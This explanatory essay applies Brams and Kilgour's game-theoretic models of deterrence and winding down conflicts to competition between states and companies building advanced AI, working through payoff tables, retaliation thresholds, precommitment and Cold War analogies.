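# Winding down AI races under threat of retaliation: game models, deterrence and their limits

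## What does it mean to wind down an AI race, and why would threats be involved?

Winding down an AI race means stepping back from a competition to build ever more powerful artificial intelligence and settling into mutual restraint, where each side holds back because the other does. The term comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. Brams and Kilgour (1987), in *Winding Down if Preemption or Escalation Occurs*, used it for two superpowers that are already in a conflict or an arms race and have some chance of getting out. They were writing about the Cold War, so applying their ideas to AI extends them beyond the cases they had in mind.

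Threats are involved because each side is tempted to abandon restraint. A side that holds back while its rival races may lose outright, so each wants some assurance that the other would not gain by racing. The threat of retaliation is one way to provide that assurance.

### Who races, and for what

The competitors are states with AI programmes, above all the United States and China, and the companies that build the most capable models. Companies race for customers and investment, and states race for power. In an interview that Schneider published as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, compared the systems that companies are trying to build to a country of ten million Nobel-level polymaths. He expected such systems to speed up a state's economy and science, and to matter for intelligence work and the control of drone swarms.

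Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a further step, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that ASI might bring. A state could become able to subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, or it could gain a "strategic monopoly" that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves every rival at its mercy. The larger advantage is more commonly called a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader.

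It is uncertain whether anyone could win such a prize. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be enough for a DSA. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A DSA might require a lead of, say, fifteen steps in capability, while a lead of one step would give no dominance at all. A lead that large is hard to open while rivals can steal a model by copying its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or sabotage the data centre that runs it.

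They may well be right, but belief in the prize is enough to drive a race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller similarly argues that leaders who think a rival is close to a disarming breakthrough may attack out of fear, even if the breakthrough is a technical fantasy.

The fear of stopping alone depends a lot on how close the competitors are. In late 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called even this delay substantial, because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. On those figures, a company that stopped for a year while the others continued could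 lose its whole lead. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, a Spanish report on the Schneider interview, describes the same worry between states. Amodei said that if the United States and China are neck and neck at every stage, nothing will keep either from continuing, since each has to worry about what the other builds and about being dominated by the other.

A state that pauses alone gives up its chance at superiority but still faces much of the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers all the others too.

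Winding down an AI race seems to take more than a wish to slow down, because people who have that wish can also fear being overtaken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, recorded support from the heads of the competing companies OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Yet Amodei still rejected an outright halt, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

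### Holding back, stopping and recovering

Calls to "stop the race" can refer to three situations that raise different problems.

Two rivals may both be able to race without either having started, and the task is then to keep it that way. This is the usual setting for deterrence, where the purpose of a threat is to preserve an existing peace.

Rivals may also stop while both are racing, which is the situation the appeals of 2026 address. Neither has attacked the other, but each is spending heavily, perhaps cutting corners on safety, and would prefer that both slow down. A threat cannot preserve restraint here because neither side is yet exercising any. Each must give up something it is doing now and find out whether the other has done the same.

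Recovering from a clash is even harder. One side has broken out, the other has retaliated, and both are in a position they wanted to avoid. In an AI race, the clash might be sabotage followed by counter-sabotage, and the two governments would have to end it with less trust than they had at the start.

In the 1987 paper, Brams and Kilgour model the last two situations separately. Their arms-race model gives the players a chance of escaping mutual escalation. Their crisis model, the Winding-Down Game, gives them a chance of escaping the worst outcome after both have turned to conflict. In both models, the players take the probability of escape, usually written w, as given. The models do not describe the negotiation or inspection that would produce it.

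Another possibility is that one side has broken out and the other has given way. Brams and Kilgour call breaking out "preemption", which means moving first to a noncooperative position. In an AI race, that means surging ahead of a rival that is holding back. Their earlier paper, *Optimal Deterrence*, mentions a way back. The side that lost out threatens to move to the mutually worst outcome with a probability above some threshold, and the other side's rational reply is to return to restraint. The threat temporarily hurts the side that makes it. They add that in the arms-race version, the player who leads the way back from mutual escalation loses nothing by doing so. This result applies to an idealised game, whereas an AI developer that paused first might lose months before it knew whether its rival had followed.

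### Two small games

Game theorists reduce a rivalry like this to a table. Two players, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race, and each of the four combinations gives each player a payoff, a number for how much that player likes the outcome. In the tables below, a player's best outcome is worth 1, the second-best 0.6, the third-best 0.3 and the worst 0. Mutual restraint is always second-best, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

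The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, they collide, which is the worst outcome for both.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, 0.3 | 0, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) opens with a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each a deal. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. In a race, keeping silent corresponds to holding back.

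| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The tables differ only in which outcome is worst for each side. In Chicken it is both sides racing, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is being left behind while the other side races. Which game fits AI is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to set out the case for racing, which they then argue against.

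The numbers are illustrative, not measured. For much of what follows, only their order matters, so 4, 3, 2 and 1 would work as well. Their size matters when outcomes are uncertain, for instance when a side might or might not retaliate. A value of 0.6 for mutual restraint then means that a player likes it exactly as much as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

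### Why restraint does not hold by itself

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual restraint is not a Nash equilibrium in either game. If B holds back, A gets 0.6 by holding back too and 1 by racing, so A races. The same reasoning applies to B.

The actual outcome depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does (a payoff of 1 rather than 0.6 if the rival holds back, and 0.3 rather than 0 if it races), so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 0.3, although both would get 0.6 if they both held back.

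Chicken has two equilibria in which one side races and the other gives way, and each side prefers the one in which it races. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. With these payoffs, each would race with probability 4/7, which gives racing and holding back the same expected payoff, about 0.43. Both sides would then race at the same time in roughly one case out of three.

In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare uses this to identify a problem with how strategists explained the Cold War. They commonly modeled nuclear rivalry as Chicken, yet the peace between the superpowers corresponds to a cell of the table that rational players would leave. The model lacked something needed to explain that peace, and an account of restraint between AI rivals based only on these tables would lack the same thing.

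Promises to cooperate are not enough without a way to enforce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* works through a prisoner's dilemma in which the players agree to cooperate and then move one after the other. If the first player keeps the agreement, the second does better by breaking it. The first player foresees this and breaks it too. Game theorists call such unenforceable promises cheap talk.

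A government could change the payoffs by fining companies that race. A heavy enough fine might bring the 1 in the table below 0.6, which would remove the temptation to race. States have no authority above them that could do the same, so Hendrycks and colleagues start from the premise that each state will rely on its own strength.

Repetition can also help, because players who expect to meet again can punish today's move tomorrow. Under a simple rule that game theorists call GRIM, a player holds back until the other side races, then races forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash noted in the early 1950s that this rule is an equilibrium when the prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely. On the scale used here, a player who breaks out gets 1 once and 0.3 in every later round, while restraint brings 0.6 each round. Restraint therefore does at least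 as well if, after each round, the chance of another is at least 4/7, or about 57%. At exactly 4/7, both courses have an expected total of 1.4.

Those odds may not hold in an AI race. If one side wins a DSA, there is no next round in which to punish it, and a player who expects a round to be the last has no reason to hold back in it. Repeated play supports restraint much better in a long contest of small steps than in a race for a single prize.

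### What a threat adds

Brams and Kilgour define deterrence as a policy of threatening to retaliate against an attack in order to prevent it. In an AI race, the "attack" is the breakout, and retaliation is whatever the other side does to make the breakout a net loss. The other side might speed up its own programme, cut off the supply of chips, or sabotage the rival's project. Sabotage is the central response in a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

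To work, a threat has to hurt its target if carried out, and the target has to believe it. Zagare calls a threat capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than if the target had held back, and credible if carrying it out would be rational for the side that made it. The two games differ in whether the threat is credible. Suppose that only A is tempted to break out, and that B can either give way or race as well after seeing A race. B announces in advance that it will race if A does.

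With the Chicken payoffs the threat is capable, since carrying it out would drop A from 0.6 to 0. If A believes the threat, A holds back and neither side gains by changing its plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a threat that B would not carry out. If A raced anyway, B would get 0.3 for giving way and 0 for a collision, so B would give way. Game theorists rule out such cases by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, meaning that every threat in it would be rational to carry out if the moment came. They find one by reasoning backwards from the last move. Here, A can work out that B would give way, so A races and gets 1. Brams (1987), in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Rational, and Will Star Wars Help?*, says the central problem with deterrence is that retaliating may leave the victim of an attack worse off than not retaliating.

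With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, B's threat is credible. Once A has raced, B gets 0.3 by racing and 0 by holding back, so B would race. A would then get only 0.3, so it prefers to hold back. The problem returns if B is also tempted to race first, because B could break out after A had committed to restraint. To restrain both sides, the arrangement must give each enough time to detect the other's breakout and respond before it is too late to compete for the prize.

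Deterrence therefore depends on information as well as payoffs. A government deciding whether to hold back has to judge whether it would detect a rival's breakout in time, and whether its retaliation would do enough damage to deter the rival. It also has to guess what the rival believes about both. Can a threat of retaliation keep both sides restrained under those conditions, and what must each side know for it to work?

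## How does the winding-down game work?

In the simplest account of deterrence, one side breaks out, its rival either retaliates or gives way, and the game ends. Brams and Kilgour extended a simpler model, the Deterrence Game, into the Winding-Down Game, in which a conflict can also end well. They built a parallel pair of models for arms races.

| Underlying game | Without a way out | With a way out | What the players may escape |
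|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Deterrence Game | Winding-Down Game | Conflict, the worst outcome for both |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Deescalation Game | Arms-Reduction Game | Mutual escalation, the next-worst outcome for both |

Their main finding is that restraint stays stable only if the threat of retaliation grows at an increasing rate as winding down becomes more likely. The formulas below are reconstructed from the abstract of their 1987 paper, so their notation may differ. The AI examples are added here to illustrate the theory.

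### The Deterrence Game

In the Deterrence Game, each player chooses a level of preemption, from none to full, and a probability of retaliating if the other side preempts. Players in ordinary Chicken choose only whether to hold back or race.

Brams and Kilgour assume that the higher the level of preemption, the more likely the rival is to interpret it as noncooperative and retaliate. Small moves are ambiguous. A government that hires more AI researchers might be preparing to break out of a pact, or it might want better weather forecasts, and a rival would probably not retaliate. A secret data centre ten times the size of any other is much harder to explain innocently. The simplest way to quantify this is to treat the level as the probability that the rival reads the move as hostile, so a level of 0.2 means one chance in five.

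A large move might also be more likely to provoke retaliation because it does more damage. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, describes a model in which the probability of retaliation rises with the damage the victim has suffered and falls with how much the victim would lose by retaliating. Brams and Kilgour instead make retaliation depend on how the move is interpreted.

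The game then runs as follows.

1. Each player chooses a level of preemption and a probability of retaliation.
2. If neither player reads the other's move as hostile, mutual restraint continues.
3. If both read the other's move as hostile, they are in conflict.
4. If only one player's move looks hostile, the other retaliates with the probability it chose. Retaliation puts both in conflict. Without it, the player who broke out wins.

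A government either retaliates or doesn't, so a retaliation probability between 0 and 1 can be read as the rival's uncertainty about what the government will do. It can also describe a deliberate gamble. O'Neill recounts the strategist Thomas Schelling's suggestion that a threat to run some risk of disaster might work where a rival would dismiss a threat of certain mutual destruction. The model treats the chosen probability as a commitment and leaves out whether a player would honour it.

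### The retaliation threshold

Suppose that B is holding back and A is thinking about breaking out completely, in a way that B could not mistake for anything else. B retaliates with probability p. On the scale used in the Chicken table above, A gets 1 if B gives way and 0 if B retaliates, so breaking out is worth 1 − p on average. Holding back is worth r, the value that A places on mutual restraint. A does at least as well by holding back if 1 − p is no greater than r, which gives

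p ≥ 1 − r

The retaliation threshold is the lowest probability of retaliation that makes preemption unprofitable. With r = 0.6, it is 0.40, so preemption can be unprofitable even if B probably won't retaliate.

A partial breakout does not help A. Suppose A chooses a level of 0.5 and B's retaliation probability is also 0.5. Half the time, B reads the move as harmless and A gets 0.6. Otherwise, A has an even chance of getting 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5. A's average payoff is therefore 0.55, more than the 0.5 from breaking out fully but less than the 0.6 from holding back. A smaller move reduces the risk and the possible gain in the same proportion, so the threshold for the retaliation probability stays at 0.40 for every level. Below that threshold, A's best move is to break out fully.

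This result depends on the assumption that A gains no advantage from a move B reads as harmless, which may overstate how well deterrence works. In an actual AI race, an advance would help A even if B didn't notice it. Brams and Kilgour's Threat Game, discussed below, makes the payoffs depend directly on how far each side has gone.

When both players hold back and both threaten to retaliate with a probability at or above the threshold, neither can gain by changing its plan. Brams and Kilgour call this the Deterrence Equilibrium. Brams says that threats in the Deterrence Game can always stabilise the cooperative outcome. This is because the threshold, 1 − r, lies between 0 and 1 as long as restraint is better than the worst outcome and worse than winning, so some probability of retaliation is high enough to deter.

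The threshold that B must meet depends on A's payoffs, so a government setting its threat has to estimate how much its rival values restraint. James and Harvey's 1989 paper, *Threat Escalation and Crisis Stability*, applies a related Brams and Kilgour model to the Cold War. On a scale where winning is worth 1, it values the status quo at 3/4 for the United States and 2/3 for the Soviet Union, which James and Harvey thought was less attached to existing arrangements. On those values, the United States would have to retaliate with a probability of at least 1/3 to deter the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union would need a probability of only 1/4 to deter the United States.

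### Adding a chance of winding down

In the Winding-Down Game, players escape conflict with probability w and stay in the worst outcome with probability 1 − w. For now, we assume that escape returns them to mutual restraint, worth r. Conflict is then worth wr on average instead of 0.

If A breaks out fully, it gets 1 with probability 1 − p and an average of wr with probability p. Comparing this with r gives a new threshold:

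p ≥ (1 − r) / (1 − wr)

If r = 0.6 and w = 0.5, conflict is now worth 0.3 to A, so the average payoff from breaking out is 1 − 0.7p. This is no more than 0.6 only if p is at least about 0.57. A threat to retaliate half the time, which would have been enough when conflict was final, no longer deters A.

The arms-race models work in the same way with different payoffs. In the Deescalation Game the preemptive move is an escalation of the arms race, and the punishment is that the rival escalates too. Both sides racing is worth m, which is better than being left behind. A gets 1 if B lets the escalation pass and m if B answers it, so the threshold is (1 − r)/(1 − m). The Arms-Reduction Game adds a chance w of getting from mutual escalation back to restraint, and the threshold becomes

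p ≥ (1 − r) / (1 − m − w(r − m))

The table gives the thresholds for r = 0.6 and m = 0.3. The row for w = 0 describes the Deterrence Game and the Deescalation Game, which have no way out.

| Chance of winding down, w | Threshold with Chicken payoffs | Threshold with prisoner's dilemma payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every formula here is the same fraction. The numerator is A's gain from getting away with a breakout instead of holding back. The denominator is the difference, for A, between getting away with it and suffering retaliation. A way out of conflict makes retaliation hurt A less, which shrinks the denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged.

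It also explains why the threshold rises faster as w increases. With the Chicken payoffs, each 0.1 increase in w lowers the denominator by 0.06. When w goes from 0 to 0.1, the denominator falls from 1 to 0.94 and the threshold rises by less than 0.03. When w goes from 0.9 to 1, the denominator falls from 0.46 to 0.40 and the threshold rises by 0.13, about five times as much.

In the prisoner's dilemma, deterrence requires a stronger threat at every value of w below 1, because a mutual race is a milder punishment than a collision. At w = 1 the difference disappears, because retaliation always leads back to restraint. If retaliation is certain, an aggressor then gets exactly what it would have had by staying put, so A is deterred only in the sense that it has nothing to gain.

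Scholars disagreed about which column applied to the superpowers. O'Neill reports that Zagare derived a prisoner's dilemma from axioms about mutual deterrence, and that Brams and Kilgour criticised the assumptions and arrived at Chicken. James and Harvey also preferred Chicken for crises, arguing that a nuclear exchange must be worse for a state than being coerced. The prisoner's dilemma fits arms building more naturally, because each side would rather pay for an arms race than be the only one without arms.

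### Does an easier exit make conflict more likely?

In the model, an easy way out of conflict lowers the expected penalty for starting one. Suppose two governments that have agreed to limit AI training also set up a hotline and a procedure for ending any round of sabotage. If each expects the other to retaliate with probability 0.5, and r is 0.6, their pact holds as long as w, the chance of winding down, is no more than one in three. If the hotline raised w above that, breaking out would become profitable, even though the threats had not changed. If each expected retaliation with probability 0.8, the limit on w would be about 0.83.

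Governments may still want a way out, because deterrence sometimes fails for reasons outside the model, such as an accident, and a way out is then very valuable. If retaliation is always exactly at the threshold, the chance that a breakout leaves both sides stuck in the worst outcome is p(1 − w). With the Chicken payoffs, this is 40% when w = 0, 29% when w = 0.5 and 15% when w = 0.8. As w rises, retaliation becomes more likely but lasting disaster becomes less likely. The danger comes from improving the way out while leaving the threat unchanged.

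The threshold also depends a good deal on what follows the exit. The formulas assume that the two sides return to restraint as if nothing had happened, which seems optimistic, since a real clash would cause damage and probably reduce trust. If the conflict ended in a settlement worth only 0.4 to the aggressor, a guaranteed exit would raise the Chicken threshold to 0.67 instead of 1. The general formula is (1 − r)/(1 − wv), where v is what the aggressor can expect from a settlement. A settlement that takes away the aggressor's gains and leaves it somewhat worse off than before is much easier to combine with deterrence than one that restores its original position. This extension is simple algebra and not a result from the 1987 paper.

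Making it easier to wind down weakens the punishment, but it can also make the threat more believable, because retaliating becomes less harmful to the player who does it. With the Chicken payoffs, B gets 0.3 by giving way and an average of 0.6w by retaliating, so it prefers to retaliate when w is above 0.5.

Recent models with different machinery show the same dependence on how much retaliation hurts. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a coalition answers an attack according to a voting rule that it fixed in advance, and a larger cost of retaliation for the adversary widens the range in which deterrence succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike. The strike succeeds with probability π and otherwise brings damage D, and the striker also pays a cost I.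 Breaking even requires a prize worth

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If we ignore the cost I, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least as large as the damage. If the chance of success is one in ten, the prize must be at least nine times as large as the damage. Anything that reduces the expected damage, as winding down does, also reduces the prize needed to justify a strike.

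The same paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes the loser has no credible second strike because the leader dominates it in every domain. In the Winding-Down Game, that would mean p = 0, and no value of r below 1 would make restraint stable. The assumption is plausible once a leader has won, but less clearly right during the race, when a rival may still be able to act.

### The path back to restraint

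The models take w as given, but a player can deliberately start the way back that Brams and Kilgour mention in *Optimal Deterrence*. The payoffs above help fill in its steps.

The game begins after a successful breakout, in which A has surged ahead and gets 1, while B has given way and gets 0.3. B would like to return to mutual restraint but has no reason to race, since that would lead to a collision. B can instead threaten to cause the collision with probability p unless A returns to restraint. A can expect 1 − p if it stays ahead and gets 0.6 if it returns, so it should return whenever p is above 0.40. This is the same threshold that would have deterred the breakout in the first place.

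Making the threat leaves B worse off until A goes back. With p = 0.5 and no chance of winding down, B can expect only 0.15 while A stays put, compared with 0.3 for accepting defeat. Once A goes back, B gets 0.6. They are then in the Deterrence Equilibrium, so A has no reason to leave again.

In the arms-race version, both sides are already escalating and get 0.3 each. The right to retaliate seems to be why a side loses nothing by de-escalating first. B can switch from racing to a policy of holding back but always retaliating if A races. If A keeps racing, B does too, and both still get 0.3. If A also holds back, both get 0.6.

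B loses nothing by its move only if it is certain to respond immediately. If B would respond only 80% of the time, its expected payoff against an A that carries on drops from 0.3 to 0.24. If B delays, it also loses whatever ground A gains in the meantime.

This path is in tension with the retaliation threshold. If players are known to be good at finding their way back from mutual escalation, w is high in practice, and a player considering escalation has less to fear. The path back from a successful breakout has the opposite effect. If A expects B to make its threat and force a return to restraint, A has less to gain from breaking out because its victory would be short-lived. This second effect depends on B keeping the power to hurt A after losing ground, which a rival facing a DSA would no longer have.

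### Matching the threat to the breakout

A threat to retaliate in full against any breach, however small, is hard to take seriously, so it matters whether a milder response would be enough. Brams and Kilgour (1987), in *Optimal Threats*, study this question with the Threat Game, which is also based on Chicken. Each player first chooses any level of preemption. The player who chose the lower level may then retaliate, but if the levels are equal, neither may. The payoffs depend on the Chicken payoffs and on the levels the players have reached.

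They find the Deterrence Equilibrium the most compelling solution because a player who adopts it ensures that the opponent loses by preempting at any level. In some cases the best threats are more than proportionate against small preemptions and less than proportionate against large ones.

Suppose the payoffs blend the four cells of the Chicken table in proportion to the two players' levels. If A preempts at level 0.5 while B does nothing, A gets 0.8, midway between the 0.6 of mutual restraint and the 1 of victory. If A preempts at level x, B has to respond at a level of at least 0.4x/(0.3 + 0.7x) to remove A's gain.

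| A's level of preemption | Level of retaliation B needs |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 |

B's retaliation has to be larger than A's breakout when A's level is below 1/7, and can be smaller above that, because retaliation hurts A more the further A has gone. Full retaliation would reduce A's payoff to about 0.3, the payoff for yielding, if A has barely moved, and to 0, the payoff for a collision, if A has committed itself completely. Each unit of retaliation therefore has a stronger deterrent effect against a large breakout.

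With these payoffs, tit-for-tat, or answering in kind, is more than enough to deter large breaches but falls just short against very small ones. For two sides limiting AI training, deterring a slight overrun would therefore require a response slightly larger than the overrun. This pattern does not hold for all payoffs, which is consistent with the phrase "in some cases" in Brams and Kilgour's summary. If mutual restraint is worth 0.7 and the other payoffs stay the same, a response smaller than the breach is enough at every level, because A has less to gain from preempting and more to lose from retaliation.

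### When threats must grow to hold the line

The threats described so far are meant to maintain full restraint. In practice, rivals often try to stop after both have already escalated. *Threat Escalation and Crisis Stability* (Brams and Kilgour, 1987) applies the deterrence game to this situation, where the players want to stabilise the conflict before it gets out of control.

In James and Harvey's model, the two sides begin at a point counted as full cooperation, which means only that their rivalry is below the level of a crisis. In a crisis they move away from that point, and their final position slowly becomes the starting point for the next crisis. The Berlin Wall is one of their examples. When it went up in 1961, the United States faced a threat to its basic values and a high risk of fighting. By October the wall no longer had that effect, and the United States eventually accepted it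 as part of the European landscape.

Brams and Kilgour find that threats can stabilise such a new status quo. They also identify points of "threat escalation", where each player can stop the other from going further only by threatening it more severely than before the crisis, so trying to calm the crisis intensifies it. Stabilisation is easier close to full cooperation.

The blended payoffs from the worked version of the Threat Game illustrate this. At full restraint, each side gets 0.6, and B must be ready to retaliate at level 0.40 to deter a full breakout. If both have drifted to level 0.3, each gets about 0.57 by staying there, so A has less to lose by breaking out and B must be ready to retaliate at level 0.43. If both have drifted halfway, each gets 0.475 by staying there, and B needs level 0.525. By the same reasoning, if AI rivals had each partly broken an informal slowdown, maintaining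 it would take stronger threats than the original agreement did.

Brams and Kilgour add the paradox that both players may benefit from having created a crisis that only escalating threats may resolve. Similarly, in the example, if both sides preempt at level 0.1, each gets 0.603, slightly more than the 0.6 from full restraint. This is because the two lopsided outcomes, in which one side wins and the other yields, are worth an average of 0.65 to each player, and a little preemption by both sides gives each of these outcomes some weight. The gain is tiny and depends on treating levels of conflict as neat mixtures of four outcomes, so it is hard to know whether it corresponds to anything in a real crisis.

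### How defences can undo deterrence

Threatening to retaliate deters an attack only if the retaliation can get through the other side's defences. In the 1980s the United States was developing a nuclear missile defence that critics nicknamed Star Wars. Brams modelled its effects in a Star Wars Game, a version of the Deterrence Game in which each side's defences limit how far the other can preempt and how hard it can retaliate. Mutual preemption, which is not stable in the game without defences, becomes an equilibrium. Brams thought deterrence was most at risk when the two sides' defences were unbalanced.

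This could happen under the blended payoffs if only A has a shield and the shield limits B's retaliation to level 0.3. Deterring a full breakout takes retaliation at level 0.40, so B cannot deter one. A would then break out, suffer the most B can inflict, and still get 0.7, which is more than it had under restraint.

If both sides have a shield that limits every attack to 0.3, A can no longer break out fully, and B needs to retaliate at only about 0.24 to deter A's largest possible breakout. B can do that, so mutual restraint remains an equilibrium. But mutual preemption also becomes one. If both sides preempt up to the limit, each gets about 0.57, and a side that stepped back alone would get 0.51, so neither steps back. Without shields, all-out preemption by both sides would leave each with 0, and either would rather yield and take 0.3. Because shields make fighting less damaging, two sides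 that expect each other to preempt can get stuck doing so.

*Defensive Weapons and Star Wars* models a repeated game in which each country can punish the other in later rounds. Peace is as sustainable when both countries have shields as when neither does, but a shield on only one side is destabilising. Brams also finds a one-sided shield dangerous, but his model gives less reassuring results for balanced defences.

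In an AI race, anything that weakens retaliation would act like a missile shield. A state could disperse its data centres, build them underground, or stockpile chips before a rival cut off the supply. Many of these measures have innocent purposes, such as protecting a valuable model from theft, but they would also reduce the punishment a rival could inflict.

A defence that leaves deterrence intact when conflict is final can undermine it when conflict might wind down. If a shield limited B's retaliation to level 0.5, B could still deter a breakout if conflict were final, since that requires only 0.40. If conflict had an even chance of winding down, B would need 0.57 and could no longer deter a breakout.

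## Is a threat believable when carrying it out hurts the one who made it?

The Deterrence Equilibrium assumes that each side will carry out its threat to retaliate. With the Chicken payoffs, however, B would rather give way once A has broken out, so the threat is not subgame perfect. Retaliating with the threshold probability of 0.40 would give B an average payoff of 0.18, instead of the 0.3 it gets by giving way, and any smaller nonzero probability would also lower its payoff.

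Zagare sees a contradiction in classical deterrence theory, the Cold War thinking that relied on Chicken. To explain why neither superpower attacked, the theory has to assume that each was rational when threatened, because it weighed the damage retaliation would do, but irrational when making a threat, because it would have chosen its own worst outcome by retaliating. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) attribute the contradiction to the use of Chicken as the model. Chicken makes collision the worst outcome for both sides, so it rules out deliberate war by assumption and leaves only accidental or irrational wars.

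Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes an influential view among some strategists from the 1950s that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal but seriously threatening one could still be entirely rational. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a similar problem in ethics. Intending to harm innocent people might be the only thing likely to prevent a terrible attack, and forming that intention might do more good than harm, yet acting on it would be wrong. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, argues that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would not serve even its own interests by striking back. But if a threat is useful to make and not useful to carry out, a rival who knows this still needs some reason to believe it.

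Such doubts affected American policy. *Prisoners of Reason* (Amadae, 2015) traces them from President Nixon's 1974 directive, which ordered plans for limited nuclear strikes, to President Carter's 1980 directive, which prepared the country to fight and prevail in a prolonged nuclear war. Strategists thought that massive retaliation would be pointless once deterrence had failed, but that a smaller strike might at least help the United States win.

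Making the response smaller does not by itself make the threat believable. With the blended payoffs from the Threat Game, B gets 0.3(1 − y) if it answers a full breakout at level y, so even a slight response leaves it worse off than none. A limited response is rational only if it gains B something, such as a better settlement.

### Binding oneself in advance

Brams and Kilgour answer that a state can commit itself to retaliate before the crisis begins. In *Optimal Deterrence*, they reject the philosopher David Gauthier's claim that deterrence does not need such precommitments. They argue that threats without credibility are empty and invite attack, and that Gauthier's reasoning works only if the retaliator has bound itself to act.

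Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, shows how this works in a crisis game. If both players escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium Slantchev considers most plausible, each player escalates 20% of the time and can expect −0.2. Now suppose player 2 first "burns its bridges", making it impossible to back down. Player 1 then gets −5 if it escalates and −1 if it doesn't, so it backs down and player 2 gets 1.

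In the running example, B would commit in advance to retaliating if, and only if, A broke out. A would then get 0.6 by holding back and 0 by breaking out. The equilibrium is subgame perfect because B no longer has a later choice it would want to change.

The commitment must be irreversible, and the rival must be able to see it. Slantchev illustrates the second condition with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device that retaliates automatically, without telling the Americans. A government can also hand the decision to someone less tempted to back down, such as its military, though a rival may not believe that the government has given up control.

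A subtler method is to station forces where an attacker cannot avoid them. American troops in Western Europe were too few to defeat the Red Army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Their presence also meant that the Soviet Union would have to attack in strength, which would leave little doubt about its intentions. That made it harder for the Soviets to use "salami tactics", advancing in steps too small to trigger retaliation.

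Automatic retaliation is dangerous because warning systems make mistakes. A 1% chance of a false alarm each year means about a 26% chance of at least one over thirty years. If the system responded to an alarm only 40% of the time, which is just enough to deter A in the running example, the chance of an accidental collision over the same period would be about 11%.

The danger is smaller when the automatic response is mild. Slantchev points out that many countries have procedures that impose tariffs automatically when another country subsidises its exports. An AI agreement might work similarly if a law stopped chip exports as soon as inspectors reported a violation. A mistake would then be harmful but reversible. However, the penalty might not be large enough to deter a breakout.

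Binding commitments can also make things worse if both sides make them. In Chicken, A would like to bind itself to racing so that B has to give way, but if B has bound itself to retaliate, both get their worst outcome. Zagare cites several studies of past crises that found no support for irrevocable hard-line commitments as a bargaining tactic. He also cites a statistical study by Paul Huth, which found that firm but flexible negotiation and tit-for-tat military deployments were associated with success in protecting allies from attack. This evidence counts against committing to a hard line whatever the rival does, but much less against promising to hold back for as long as the rival also holds back.

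### Leaving something to chance

A state might be unwilling to start a disaster but willing to run some risk of one. Schelling (1980) called a threat to run such a risk "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. If one person in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive.

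Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a total war on each spin. Its owner turns it on and cannot stop it until the rival complies. The owner never has to decide to start a war, so the rival cannot count on the owner backing down.

The risk has to be moderate because it begins before the rival can comply. Suppose A has broken out and would need a week to return to restraint. If B's box has a 5% chance of causing a collision each day, the chance of disaster that week is about 30%. B can then expect about 0.42, more than the 0.3 it gets by giving way. At 10% a day, the risk over the week is about 52% and B can expect only 0.29, so it would do better not to start the box. As Schelling noted, a threat of this kind can defeat its purpose if it is too big.

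A would normally comply too, because the box will eventually cause a collision. But A may be close to winning the race. If winning would let A shut the box down, then at a risk of 5% a day, A does better to refuse whenever it can win within 16 days. A slow build-up of risk therefore works poorly against a breakout that is nearly complete.

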